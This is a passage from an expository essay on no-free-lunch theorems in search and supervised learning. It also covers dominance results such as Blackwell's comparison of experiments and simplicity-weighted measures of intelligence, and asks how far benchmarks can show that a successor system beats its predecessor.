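With three points and two values, there are four classes: the functions with no 1s, one 1, two 1s and three 1s. Of the 255 possible sets, 15 are closed, or about 6%. With four points, 31 of 65,535 are closed, and with eight points, about 4 in 10^75 are.

McDermott rejects the argument that, because closed sets are rare, the theorem almost never applies. Nobody draws the problems they care about at random from all possible sets. Under such a draw, any particular set would be just as improbable, including the set of problems people really face. The rarity of closed sets therefore shows very little about whether that set is closed.

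Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, based on the fact that in most real searches some points are neighbours and others aren't. Three consecutive places along a road might have heights of 1, 2 and 3. Shuffling the heights can put the lowest place next to the highest. If the problems of interest never include such a jump, the set isn't closed under shuffling and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Streeter proved that a weighting that favours functions with short descriptions also lets some algorithms do better than others on average.

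The choice of problems can create a ranking even in a very small search space. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, compared all 24 fixed orders of checking four points. Over the full set of 16 functions with values 0 and 1, the results agreed with the theorem. Stable rankings appeared when Sroka built two new benchmarks by adding and subtracting the same functions. These rankings are real, but they depend on the benchmark as much as on the algorithms.

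McDermott also reviews newer theorems that start from a few chosen algorithms and construct a small set of problems on which those algorithms tie. In the example with values 0 and 1, the functions 010 and 001 form such a set, because the predecessor and the successor each succeed on one of them. An algorithm that checked b and then c would succeed on both. McDermott notes that the published examples are toy problems too, and that nobody has yet used these theorems to find a loss on a problem of practical interest.

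### Searching continuous spaces

The 1997 theorem assumes finitely many points and values. Wolpert and Macready point out that this always holds on a digital computer, which stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Pure mathematics also allows continuous spaces, and Auger and Teytaud concluded that no such theorem holds for them. In reply, *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free* (Vose, 2015) argues that their conclusion comes from an extra requirement that functions be measurable, which roughly means regular enough for integration to make sense. Without that requirement, the link between ties and closure extends to spaces of any size.

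*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (Alabert, Berti and colleagues, 2017) shows that whether all algorithms tie on a continuous space depends on how regular the random function is. If every point between 0 and 1 gets its own independent random value, the values already seen give no information about the others, and all algorithms tie. Alabert and colleagues doubt that functions this irregular could model any real phenomenon. Under the ordinary assumptions that the random function is measurable and its values have finite variance, all algorithms can tie only if the function is essentially constant, which leaves nothing to search for.

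### Training a champion through self-play

In *self-play*, players train against each other to produce a champion, which then faces an outside opponent. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready proved that some self-play training methods are better than others, even when every possible game gets equal weight. They score the champion's chosen move by its worst payoff against any reply, including replies that never came up in training. This violates the 1997 theorem's assumption that the score depends only on the values seen.

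In their small example, a player has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every payoff is 1/2 or 1, so there are 16 possible games. Suppose training covers one reply to each move and finds a payoff of 1/2 for move 1 and 1 for move 2. Then the worst payoff for move 1 must be 1/2. For move 2 it is 1/2 or 1, depending on the untested reply, so it averages 3/4.

One rule picks the move with the better training result, and a second rule picks the move with the worse one. Both pick move 1 if the results are equal. The first rule scores higher in four of the 16 games and ties in the other 12, so it dominates the second. This is compatible with Leike and Hutter's theorem, because none of the 16 games rewards a low worst-case payoff.

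The choice of what to test also matters. Wolpert and Macready compared testing every reply to one move with testing a single reply to each of many moves. In games with many replies and payoffs anywhere between 0 and 1, testing every reply to one move gives a worst-case payoff about 37% higher on average than choosing a move blindly, while spreading the tests across moves gives only a slight advantage. Biological coevolution typically has no champion whose score depends on untested replies, and in that setting they find that all search methods again perform equally well on average.

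### Repeated checks and running time

Many real algorithms sometimes check the same point twice. In the example with values 0 and 1, an algorithm that checks a twice finds a 1 on four of the eight functions. The predecessor, which checks a and then b, finds a 1 on those four and on two more. Remembering earlier checks therefore improves the average result over all possible functions. Wolpert and Macready's theorem doesn't capture this improvement because it counts only checks of distinct points. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that revisiting points breaks the closure condition that the tie depends on.

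The theorem doesn't cover running time either, because Wolpert and Macready explicitly exclude scores based on time. If all functions were equally likely, algorithms would tie on the values they found, so the best choice would be the one that needs the least computation.

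## Averaging over every possible learning problem, and choosing systems by test score

Unlike a search algorithm, which can check a point before settling on it, a learner has to guess about cases it has never seen. The philosopher David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what could justify such guesses. The sun has risen every day so far, but it doesn't follow logically that it will rise tomorrow. Past success can't justify the prediction either, because "such predictions have worked before, so they will work again" is a prediction of the same kind, which makes the argument circular. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, compare the no-free-lunch theorems about learning to the first half of Hume's argument, because the theorems show that a learner's failure on unseen cases never contradicts the data. To conclude that nothing could justify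 the learner, one also needs the second half, the argument about circularity.

### Counting the functions that fit the data

Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels. A *target function* gives every input its correct label, and each target function is a separate task. The learner sees the correct labels of m inputs, its *training set*, and then predicts the labels of other inputs.

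*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a counting argument to show how little a training set determines about the target function. The training set fixes the function at m of the n possible inputs and leaves the other n − m free. Each free input can have any of k labels, so exactly k^(n − m) target functions fit the data. Fixing the label of one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so k^(n − m − 1) of the fitting functions assign it that label. Each label is therefore correct for that input in 1/k of the fitting functions, whatever the training data were.

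Sterkenburg and Grünwald use oatmeal as an example. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty. Each of the other two could be tasty or not, so 2^2 = 4 target functions remain possible.

| Truth about the two untried kinds | Errors when predicting "not tasty" for both | Errors when predicting "tasty" for both |
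|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Both are tasty | 2 | 0 |

Both predictions average one error. If the four functions count equally, six bad bowls are no evidence about the other two kinds.

Cullen Schaffer published a theorem of this type in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance", and Wolpert gave a fuller treatment in 1996. Both measure *off-training-set error*, the error rate on inputs outside the training set. If there are two labels and all target functions get equal weight, every learner has an average off-training-set error of one half, so a learner that expects past patterns to continue does no better on average than one that expects them to reverse.

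The result depends on the scoring rule. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, objects that the strongest version treats every wrong prediction as equally bad, which is unreasonable when predictions come in degrees. If the labels are 0 and 1 and the penalty is the squared distance from the truth, a learner that always predicts 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 on every input. One that always predicts 1 has a penalty of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5 over all target functions. The first learner does better on average, even though all target functions are weighted equally.

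The difficulty remains even when a learner has experience with earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a learner that has seen several complete target functions and has to predict the next one. The whole series is one large function that maps each position to a target function, so the same count applies. A learner therefore needs some *inductive bias* from the start, a preference for one guess about unseen cases over another when the data allow both.

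Their numerical example shows how natural such a bias can feel. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit. Most people would guess that every number goes to itself, so 0 goes to 0. But the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken as a remainder after division by 19, also fits, and it takes 0 to 9. Each function belongs to a family of 361, the first to the straight lines and the second to the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, so family size gives no reason to prefer the first. Neither do the data. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the theorems therefore correspond to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", a later puzzle than Hume's. In Goodman's riddle, past observations always fit several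 patterns that disagree about the future.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to weighting every possible learning problem equally. Equal weights make every unseen label a coin toss, however much data the learner has, so assuming them amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert had asked users of an algorithm to show that the real distribution of problems favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert should first justify the equal weights, which seems right as a defence of using the algorithm. But someone who certifies a result is offering a guarantee and has to supply whatever assumption it needs, even if equal weights are a poor alternative.

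### A task that defeats each learner

A well-known theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) gives a weaker result without weighting tasks. It covers tasks with two labels and learners whose training set is at most half as large as the set of possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a task on which its expected error is at least one quarter, although another learner solves that task perfectly. This error is measured over all inputs, including those in the training set.

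To prove this, suppose the training set has m examples, and take 2m equally likely inputs. The learner has seen at most m of them, so the next input is new with a probability of at least one half. Averaged over all 2^(2m) ways of labelling the inputs, the learner is wrong about a new input half the time. Its average error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and its error on at least one labelling must be at least that high. A rival that ignores the data and always predicts that labelling makes no mistakes on it. Hirata (2025) published a computer-checked version of the theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

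The proof averages over labellings only to show that a bad one exists, so the theorem holds even if most of those labellings never occur in practice. It is much weaker than Wolpert's result. It doesn't imply that learners perform equally well, or that the bad task is common or resembles anything people want to learn. A theorem of this kind can hold even when, for every learner, another succeeds on all the same tasks and some others, as in Gordon Belot's "better-but-no-best" results.

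The theorem also requires enough unseen inputs. If a few inputs make up nearly all the cases, a learner may soon have seen most of the cases it will face. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) makes this precise with Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. The original theorem no longer holds if this entropy is known to be small, because its proof uses evenly spread inputs, which small entropy rules out.

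### Keeping the best or the worst test score

People often choose between learners by *cross-validation*. They hold back part of the data, train each candidate on the rest, and keep the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the held-back part. *Anti-cross-validation* does the same but keeps the candidate with the most errors. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same data and the same candidates, one using each method. Each scientist's whole procedure turns data into predictions, so it is a learner in the sense of the theorem. Averaged over all target functions, the two procedures have equal off-training-set error.

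For example, suppose that in the world with three yes-or-no questions, one system always answers yes and another always answers no. A tester compares them on question one, keeps one of them, and then scores it on questions two and three.

| Answer key | Best score on question one | Points if the tester keeps the best | Points if the tester keeps the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| YYY | Always yes | 2 | 0 |
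| YYN | Always yes | 1 | 1 |
| YNY | Always yes | 1 | 1 |
| YNN | Always yes | 0 | 2 |
| NYY | Always no | 0 | 2 |
| NYN | Always no | 1 | 1 |
| NNY | Always no | 1 | 1 |
| NNN | Always no | 2 | 0 |

Each rule wins on two keys and averages 1 point. Keeping the best is always right if only YYY and NNN can occur, and always wrong if only YNN and NYY can occur. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) proves more generally that under some distributions of target functions, cross-validation does worse than random guessing while anti-cross-validation does better.

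Wolpert says each method beats the other equally often but, as with search, this is true only if larger wins count for more. Suppose the tester picks the test question at random and uses the other two for scoring. Keeping the best then wins by 2 points on YYY and NNN, and loses by an average of two-thirds of a point on each of the other six keys. The two methods therefore have the same average score over all eight keys, although keeping the best loses on three times as many keys as it wins.

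The inputs can also be whole tasks. Wolpert describes two professors who each choose a search algorithm for every problem they are given, with a label recording whose choice did better. Suppose the professors are replaced by a system and its successor, and the successor wins on all 100 tasks in a benchmark. If ten other tasks remain and none can end in a tie, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns of wins. Each system wins most of the ten tasks in 386 patterns, and they split the tasks evenly in the other 252. If every pattern counts equally, the 100 wins don't help predict which system will do better on the other ten tasks.

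Hiding the test questions doesn't change this. Ebtekar and colleagues consider someone who keeps drawing random functions that fit the training data until one also passes a held-out test. That function is correct on the test because it was selected for passing, but its values everywhere else are still random.

So a test score can certify an improvement outside the test only if we assume some connection between the tested tasks and the rest. Wolpert notes that contests with hidden test data rely on such an assumption. Scientists almost never dispute it, although nobody has managed to express it as a distribution over problems.

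Deploying the system with the lower score would be just as reasonable only if one really believed in weighting every possible learning problem equally. Wolpert agrees that no scientist would prefer anti-cross-validation, and that target functions on which it wins are difficult to produce. The theorem doesn't estimate how often the better-scoring system does worse in practice.

### Guarantees from random test items

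Statistical learning theory offers a guarantee that seems to contradict all this. Suppose a tester draws N test items independently and at random from the population of items that matters, and then keeps whichever of c fixed candidates makes the fewest errors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove a bound which implies that the expected error of the chosen candidate exceeds that of the best one by at most

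√(ln c / 2N).

For two systems and 5,000 items, this margin is about 0.8 percentage points. Choosing the system with the lowest score gives one that is within the same margin of the worst candidate. The bound holds for every target function, so it holds however they are weighted.

Part of the explanation is that the bound covers all items, including the tested ones. In the example with a random test question, keeping the best averages 2 points over the full key and keeping the worst averages 1, and the entire difference comes from the tested question. But this can't be the whole explanation, because tested items are often a negligible share of the total. If each input has 40 yes-or-no features and all combinations are equally likely, a million examples cover less than a millionth of the possible inputs.

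Sterkenburg and Grünwald attribute the rest of the explanation to weighting all target functions equally. When there are very many inputs, a fixed candidate is right about half the time on nearly every target function. The best and worst candidates then have almost the same error, so it hardly matters which one the tester keeps. With a large random sample, keeping the worst candidate can still give a lower error, but only by a tiny amount and only where no candidate is much better than guessing.

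Wolpert has a different objection to such guarantees. The guarantees hold the unknown target function fixed and average over all the data sets that might have come up, whereas the tester has one known data set and wants to learn about the target. Using a guarantee to draw a conclusion about the target from that data set requires an assumption about which targets are likely. Wolpert is right about what to believe after seeing a particular score. But a certificate can come with a stated probability of error, and a selection procedure that rarely makes a large error, whatever the target, can provide such a certificate.

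The guarantee depends on random sampling. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives drug discovery as a case where this assumption fails. Testing a compound is expensive, so chemists choose compounds carefully, and the tested ones don't represent the rest. Benchmark designers usually choose their tasks too.

### Learners that take a model as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that the theorems treat a learner as something that takes only data. Many standard methods also need a *model*, which here means a set of candidate rules that the user thinks suitable for the problem. *Empirical risk minimization*, for example, picks the rule in the set that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Bayesian methods also need a *prior*, which gives each possibility a probability before any data arrive.

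One can then judge the method by how well it uses the model. The same bound applies, with rules replacing candidates and training examples replacing test items. With a million rules and 10,000 examples, the expected error of the chosen rule is within about 2.6 percentage points of the best rule in the set. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most training errors, ends up close to the worst rule in the set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that it is an "aberration" to call the two methods equally justified.

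This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't show that the model suits the task. If every rule in the set is bad, the method will find a bad rule. The competing learner in the textbook theorem can be the same method with a different set of rules that includes the right one. Evidence for choosing one set over another rests on further assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that justifying all of them leads back to Hume's problem. A model-relative guarantee can therefore certify that a learner does nearly as well as its assumptions allow, but not that a successor with different assumptions is better in general.

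The distinction between method and model is also less clear for neural networks. A large network can represent almost any function, so the set of rules excludes very little. Many settings of its weights fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure tends to find particular ones. Much of the inductive bias therefore comes from the procedure, and the user never states that bias explicitly.

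### Following whichever method has done best

Schurz's solution to Hume's problem, *meta-induction*, makes no assumption about which method of prediction suits the world. A meta-inductive forecaster bases its predictions on those of other methods and on how successful those methods have been so far.

The simplest version copies whichever method has the best record, but it can fail badly. Suppose one method always predicts yes, another always predicts no, and the forecaster copies the first when their records are tied. If the outcomes alternate, starting with no, the forecaster is wrong every time, though each method is right half the time. Schurz therefore favours a version that mixes the predictions and gives more weight to methods that have outperformed it. In the long run, this version does at least as well as the best method it has access to. In the short run it may fall slightly behind,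 which Schurz considers acceptable in exchange for protection against large losses.

Wolpert replies that the no-free-lunch theorem still applies. Averaged over all sequences of binary outcomes, the forecaster has the same expected error as any other method, one half. Meta-induction offers a head-to-head advantage. When it loses to a rival, it loses by a little, but it sometimes wins by a lot. He says that under standard Bayesian decision theory, such an advantage is no reason to prefer a method. He also doubts that the guarantee helps much with real science, where researchers consider few theories at a time and seldom switch between them.

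Schurz answers that the equal weights rule out in advance the only sequences on which intelligent prediction can succeed. These are the infinite sequences on which meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run, and the weights give them a total probability of zero even though there are uncountably many of them. Wolpert points out that an opposite method could win, and Schurz replies that the forecaster could include that method among those it follows. The guarantee covers only methods whose predictions the forecaster can access. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, objects that the pool of methods keeps growing, so the argument needs a notion of optimality that allows for new methods.

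Both sides seem to be right about the mathematics, but they disagree about whether a head-to-head advantage is a reason to choose a method. Someone deciding between a system and its successor could use meta-induction, keeping both and shifting weight between them as results come in. That could protect against a bad update without any assumption about future tasks. But the guarantee applies to the combination, so it doesn't certify that the successor is better, and it requires running both systems and finding out how each did.

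### From learning procedures to finished models

The theorems about learning compare procedures that receive new training data for each task. A company releasing a model usually compares two models that are already trained. One can treat a trained model as a learner that ignores its data, as Wolpert does with a fixed hypothesis, but the theorems then add nothing to the three-question example, where every fixed list of answers has the same average score.

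A result about two training procedures also doesn't show which of two finished models is better. The procedure with the lower expected error may have produced the worse model because it had an unlucky training set and the other had a lucky one. Conversely, a model's win over its predecessor on a test doesn't show that its training procedure would win again with new data.

Positive guarantees about training don't transfer directly either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the classical theory bounds the gap between training error and true error by limiting how flexible the whole class of possible models is. The guarantee doesn't depend on how simple the finished model looks, so a small class of complicated models gets the same guarantee as an equally flexible class of simple ones.

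They also describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2017) in which neural networks learned images with randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted the training labels almost perfectly, although there was no pattern to learn, and failed on new images. When trained with the real labels, the same networks did well on both the training images and new ones. The class of models was therefore too flexible for the classical guarantee, yet some of the trained models generalised well. A finished model may still be good without the guarantee, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

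A test on new items can provide such evidence without any theory of how training works. If nobody used the items to build or choose the candidates, each finished model is a fixed candidate, so the bound for random test items applies.

A trained language model can still learn in a limited sense, by using worked examples in its prompt to answer a new question while its weights stay fixed. This process turns data into predictions, so the learning theorems apply to it. If the examples cover at most half of the possible inputs, there is some labelling of the inputs on which the model's expected error is at least one quarter, however it was trained.

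## When one system is at least as good on every task

If premise 2 of the argument from dominance fails, some ways of scoring behaviour don't count as tasks, and a successor can dominate its predecessor. The simplest example is a program that gives the same answers faster, which dominates as long as no task rewards slowness. Dominance is also possible between systems that give different answers.

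### Scores that ignore a finite number of errors

Suppose a learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each bit before it appears. A coarse scoring rule gives the learner 1 point if it makes only finitely many errors and 0 otherwise. If every task uses this rule, premise 2 fails, because no single prediction can affect the score on any task.

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam applied a similar standard to Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly evidence supports a prediction. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took the goal to be a "universal learning machine", which would have to be computable and eventually learn every computable pattern. He used a *diagonal argument* to show that no such machine can exist. For any computable learner, a program can run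 the learner at each step and make the next bit the opposite of its prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the learner gets every bit wrong.

For example, let learner T predict whichever bit has come up more often so far, or 0 if the counts are equal. T starts by predicting 0, so the first bit is 1. T then predicts 1, so the second bit is 0. The counts are now equal and the cycle repeats. T therefore gets every bit of 101010… wrong, although the pattern is simple.

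*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) quotes Putnam's remark that for every learning machine T there is another that "can learn everything that T can learn and more besides". For example, if T fails on the sequence 101010…, a better learner, T′, predicts that sequence until a bit breaks the pattern, and from then on predicts whatever T would. On any other sequence, T′ makes one error when the pattern breaks and then the same errors as T. T′ therefore dominates T, because it succeeds on 101010… and wherever T does.

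No benchmark could reveal this improvement, because a finite number of predictions doesn't show whether the errors ever stop. We know that T′ dominates T only because we know how T′ works.

Belot shows that a learner can be improved to predict infinitely many more patterns at once, provided that a single program can generate them all. The improved learner switches after every error between the old learner and a method that searches the list of patterns for one that fits the data. It could make infinitely many errors only if both methods did. But Putnam's construction also applies to the improved learner, so every learner can be improved, which Belot calls a "better-but-no-best" result.

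Many pairs of learners remain unranked. Every learner has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which always predicts the opposite bit. If a learner makes finitely many errors on a sequence, its twin makes only finitely many correct predictions and fails. The two never succeed on the same sequence, so neither dominates the other. A learner that switched between them after every error would dominate both.

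Even a much improved learner fails on most sequences. Once a learner stops making errors, its predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so the sequences on which it succeeds can be put in a numbered list, but the set of all sequences is too large for any such list.

### What happens when errors count

T can win again if the score counts errors. The table shows how many errors each learner makes on the first three bits.

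| First three bits | Errors by T | Errors by T′ |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 2 |
| 011 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3 | 0 |
| 110 | 2 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |

T does better on four of the eight sequences and T′ on two, but both make 12 errors in total. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that over three predictions, every learner makes zero errors on one sequence, one error on three sequences, two errors on three sequences, and three errors on one sequence. Learners differ only in which sequences have which number of errors.

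T′ makes at most one more error than T on any sequence, however long, while T can make arbitrarily many more errors than T′. This is close to dominance, and something similar holds for learners that predict with probabilities. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) considers *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to the bit that came up. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 if that probability was one half and close to 0 if it was nearly 1.

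Suppose the successor is an equal mixture of its predecessor and a new predictor. The mixture gives any whole sequence at least half the probability that the predecessor gives it, so its total loss is never more than 1 above the predecessor's. If the predecessor gives every bit a probability of one half, it loses 1,000 over 1,000 bits. If the new predictor always predicts 1 with probability 99%, it loses about 14.5 when every bit is 1 and about 6,644 when every bit is 0. The mixture loses at most 15.5 in the first case and 1,001 in the second. It doesn't dominate its predecessor, but it can do worse by at most 1, and its possible gain has no such fixed limit.

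Mixing all computable predictors would extend this kind of guarantee to each of them, with a larger allowance for predictors with less weight. But Sterkenburg notes that, by Putnam's argument, no program can compute that mixture.

An even coarser score does allow a best learner. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* presents a theorem that Podnieks proved in 1975, in which a learner succeeds if its error rate falls towards zero, even if the errors never stop, and it may fail to answer a finite number of times. After seeing n bits, Podnieks's machine runs the first log₂ n programs on a numbered list side by side until one reproduces all n bits and supplies the next. If that prediction is wrong, the machine never uses the program again. If the tenth program on the list generates the sequence, the machine fails at most 2^10 + 20 = 1,044 times in the first million bits, or about 0.1% of the time.

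This machine succeeds on every computable sequence, so no other learner does better on any of them. Putnam's construction doesn't work against it because the construction reverses the learner's prediction at every step, and this machine may run forever without making one. Whether a best learner exists therefore depends on the scoring rule and on whether the learner must always answer. Practical users would care about both, as well as running time, which the theorem doesn't cover.

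### Better information

A system can also improve because it has better information. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, ranked signals about an unknown state of the world by the decisions they make possible. Blackwell's theorem states that one signal is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when the other is a *degraded copy* of it, meaning a signal that one could produce by adding random noise to the original without looking at the world again. In the 1951 paper, Blackwell proved that a degraded copy is never more valuable than the original, and proved the converse for worlds with two possible states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the equivalence that also covers signals with infinitely many possible readings.

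For example, suppose a machine part is equally likely to be faulty or sound. One test is right 70% of the time and another 90% of the time, whichever state the part is in. If someone flips the 90% test's result a quarter of the time, the flipped result is right with probability

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7.

The 70% test is therefore a degraded copy of the 90% test. An inspector who earns 1 point for naming the state correctly averages 0.7 points with the 70% test and 0.9 with the 90% test.

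Now suppose the inspector can either bet that the part is faulty, gaining 1 point if it is and losing 3 if it isn't, or abstain and score 0. When the 90% test reads "faulty", the bet scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average. The test reads "faulty" half the time, so the inspector averages 0.3 points per part. With the 70% test, the same bet averages 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the inspector always abstains and scores 0.

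No other payoffs can put the weaker test ahead, because an inspector with the stronger test can always flip a quarter of its results and then act as an inspector with the weaker test would. The ranking also doesn't depend on the two states being equally likely, and Blackwell showed that it is the same for average losses and worst-case losses.

Higher accuracy alone doesn't guarantee dominance. Suppose a third test reads "faulty" for half of the faulty parts and never for a sound one. An inspector who follows it is right 75% of the time, compared with 90% for the more accurate test. But if a wrong bet loses 20 points instead of 3, an inspector with the 90% test has to abstain and scores 0. The third test reads "faulty" for a quarter of all parts and is always right about them, so an inspector who bets only on those parts gains an average of 0.25 points per part. An accuracy benchmark would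 rank the 90% test well ahead, even though it is worse for this bet.

Blackwell's 1953 paper shows that when the unknown state has only two possible values, the ranking depends only on false alarms and misses. A tester who knows the lowest miss rate each test can achieve at each false-alarm rate therefore knows whether one test is at least as good for every decision about that state, including decisions nobody has tried. This is an important exception to the finite-test thesis, because measuring a few error rates can settle infinitely many tasks when they all depend on the same unknown state. In practice the rates would be estimated from a sample, so the certificate would carry a probability of error. It would also cover only decisions about that state.

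### What Blackwell's theorem assumes

Blackwell's theorem drops premise 2 because the loss depends only on the action and the true state. This rules out tasks that reward an agent for being ignorant, although real tasks sometimes do. In a blinded medical trial, for example, a doctor who learns which patients received the drug has better information but can spoil the trial.

The agent also has to know the payoffs. Suppose a task gives a point for naming the wrong state. Inspectors who don't know this and report their test's result average 0.3 with the 70% test and 0.1 with the 90% test, so those with the weaker test score higher. Inspectors who know the payoffs report the opposite result and average 0.7 and 0.9. Similarly, if an environment rewards whatever the predecessor does, a better-informed agent who knows about the reward can match the predecessor's score by taking the same action.

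Finally, the agent needs correct probabilities, because better information can make a badly calibrated system worse. An inspector who wrongly believes that the 90% test is 99% accurate will accept the bet with a 20-point penalty and lose 0.55 points per part on average. An inspector who has the 70% test and knows its accuracy will abstain and lose nothing.

An update that adds a source of information and keeps all the old ones meets Blackwell's condition, since ignoring the new source recovers the old signal. But the theorem compares the best possible uses of the two signals. A real system may use the extra information badly, and testing is needed to find out whether it does.

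### Wider coverage

A successor may also solve tasks that its predecessor could not solve with any amount of searching. Lu proposed a framework in October 2026 that distinguishes this ability from finding solutions more often. A system's *native reach* is the set of tasks for which a checker would accept some solution that the system's default permissions allow. Its *closure frontier* is the corresponding set under any permissions its interface allows. Premise 2 fails if the score depends only on whether a task is in one of these sets, because neither speed nor the choice among correct solutions affects the score.

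In Lu's program-repair experiment, each program combines four or eight yes-or-no inputs in pairs, using the operators AND, OR and XOR (which gives yes if exactly one of its two inputs is yes). The starting program uses AND everywhere, and the task is to change operators until the program gives the right output for every combination of inputs. Blind search tries the candidate programs in order, while guided search skips any that would fail on a counterexample, a combination that an earlier candidate got wrong.

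Lu ran guided search and blind search on every solvable target, trying the candidates in 16 different orders, for a total of 36,864 paired runs. With eight inputs and every operator allowed to change, guided search needed about a hundredth as many calls to the checker as blind search to reach the same coverage.

Guided search never needs more calls than blind search on any target. A correct program can't conflict with a true counterexample, so guided search skips only wrong programs and ends at the same correct one as blind search. If the score is the number of calls and no task rewards extra calls, guided search dominates. It may not save as much computation, however, because it still has to compare the skipped candidates with the stored counterexamples, and Lu doesn't count that work.

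Letting a system edit more operators does widen its coverage. If it may edit only the four that act directly on the inputs, it can solve 81 targets. If it may edit all seven, it can solve those 81 and 2,106 more.

Lu also proves that one of the new targets could not be reached under the old permissions. The target program must give yes if the first four inputs are all yes or the last four are all yes, so it must give yes when the first four are yes and the last four are no. But all three operators turn two noes into a no, so the half of the program that handles the last four inputs must give no. Under the old permissions, the final operator is a fixed AND, so the whole program also gives no.

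A benchmark could not have replaced this proof. If the checker is right, one success shows that a task is within a system's coverage, but repeated failures don't show that a task is outside it. Scores can also rise without any change in the frontier. For example, the system with the narrower permissions may edit only one operator by default, so its native reach is three targets. Making its full permissions the default raises native reach to 81, even though the interface already allowed all of those solutions.

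Wider coverage can lower a benchmark score. Blind search through 81 candidates always finishes within 81 calls. If the wider permissions leave 2,187 candidates in random order, the chance of finding any particular solution within 81 calls is 1 in 27, so the successor would fail about 96% of the time on tasks that its predecessor always solves. Lu notes that wider permissions need not improve results on a fixed budget.

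All of this depends on a reliable checker. In another of Lu's examples, a program should return an item from a three-item list, or a default value if the requested position doesn't exist. An incomplete repair passes all four tests in a small test set but returns the last item instead of the default when asked for position −1. A coverage count based on those four tests would wrongly include the task as solved.

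Coverage can also be too coarse to separate a useful system from a useless one. Lu compares a procedure that picks one of 64 programs at random with one that computes the right program half the time and guesses otherwise. The first succeeds on about 2% of attempts and the second on about 51%, but they have the same coverage. A language model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability also covers any task whose solution is a text short enough for it to write. Such systems differ in coverage only when a firm limit, such as a ban on certain edits, rules out some solutions.

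## Which tasks count, and with what weight

Most real updates make a system better at some tasks and worse at others, even after people have ruled out perverse scoring rules. Dominance can't rank the old and new systems in that case, and coverage is often too coarse to help. To say which system is better overall, someone has to decide how much each task counts, either by keeping every task and giving some more weight than others or by leaving out the tasks that don't matter.

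### Weighting environments by their simplicity

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They include every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight.

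They measure simplicity by program length. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an environment e, written K(e), is the number of bits in the shortest program that describes e on a fixed universal computer, the *reference machine*. The environment gets a weight of 2^(−K(e)), so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit environment counts for about a thousandth and a 20-bit one for about a millionth. A weighting of this kind is a *universal prior*. The *Legg-Hutter intelligence* of a policy π is its weighted total score:

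Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(e)) × V(π, e) over all computable environments e.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on it too. For example, the expected answer to "What follows 2, 4, 6, 8?" is 10, although more complicated formulas also fit the sequence.

Legg-Hutter intelligence can rank two systems even when neither dominates the other. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very basic learner. For each observation, the learner records which actions led to reward, picks the best of them 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Deep Blue wins at chess, and the learner wins in many simple environments that Deep Blue can't handle. The learner ranks higher because chess takes a much longer program to describe than those environments do, and so gets much less weight.

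A second learner, whose records cover the last two cycles instead of one, ranks even higher. It connects each action with the one before, so unlike the first learner, it can do well in an environment that rewards the agent whenever it changes its action. The second learner doesn't dominate the first, because any policy that behaves differently does worse in some environment, but its losses carry less weight than its gains.

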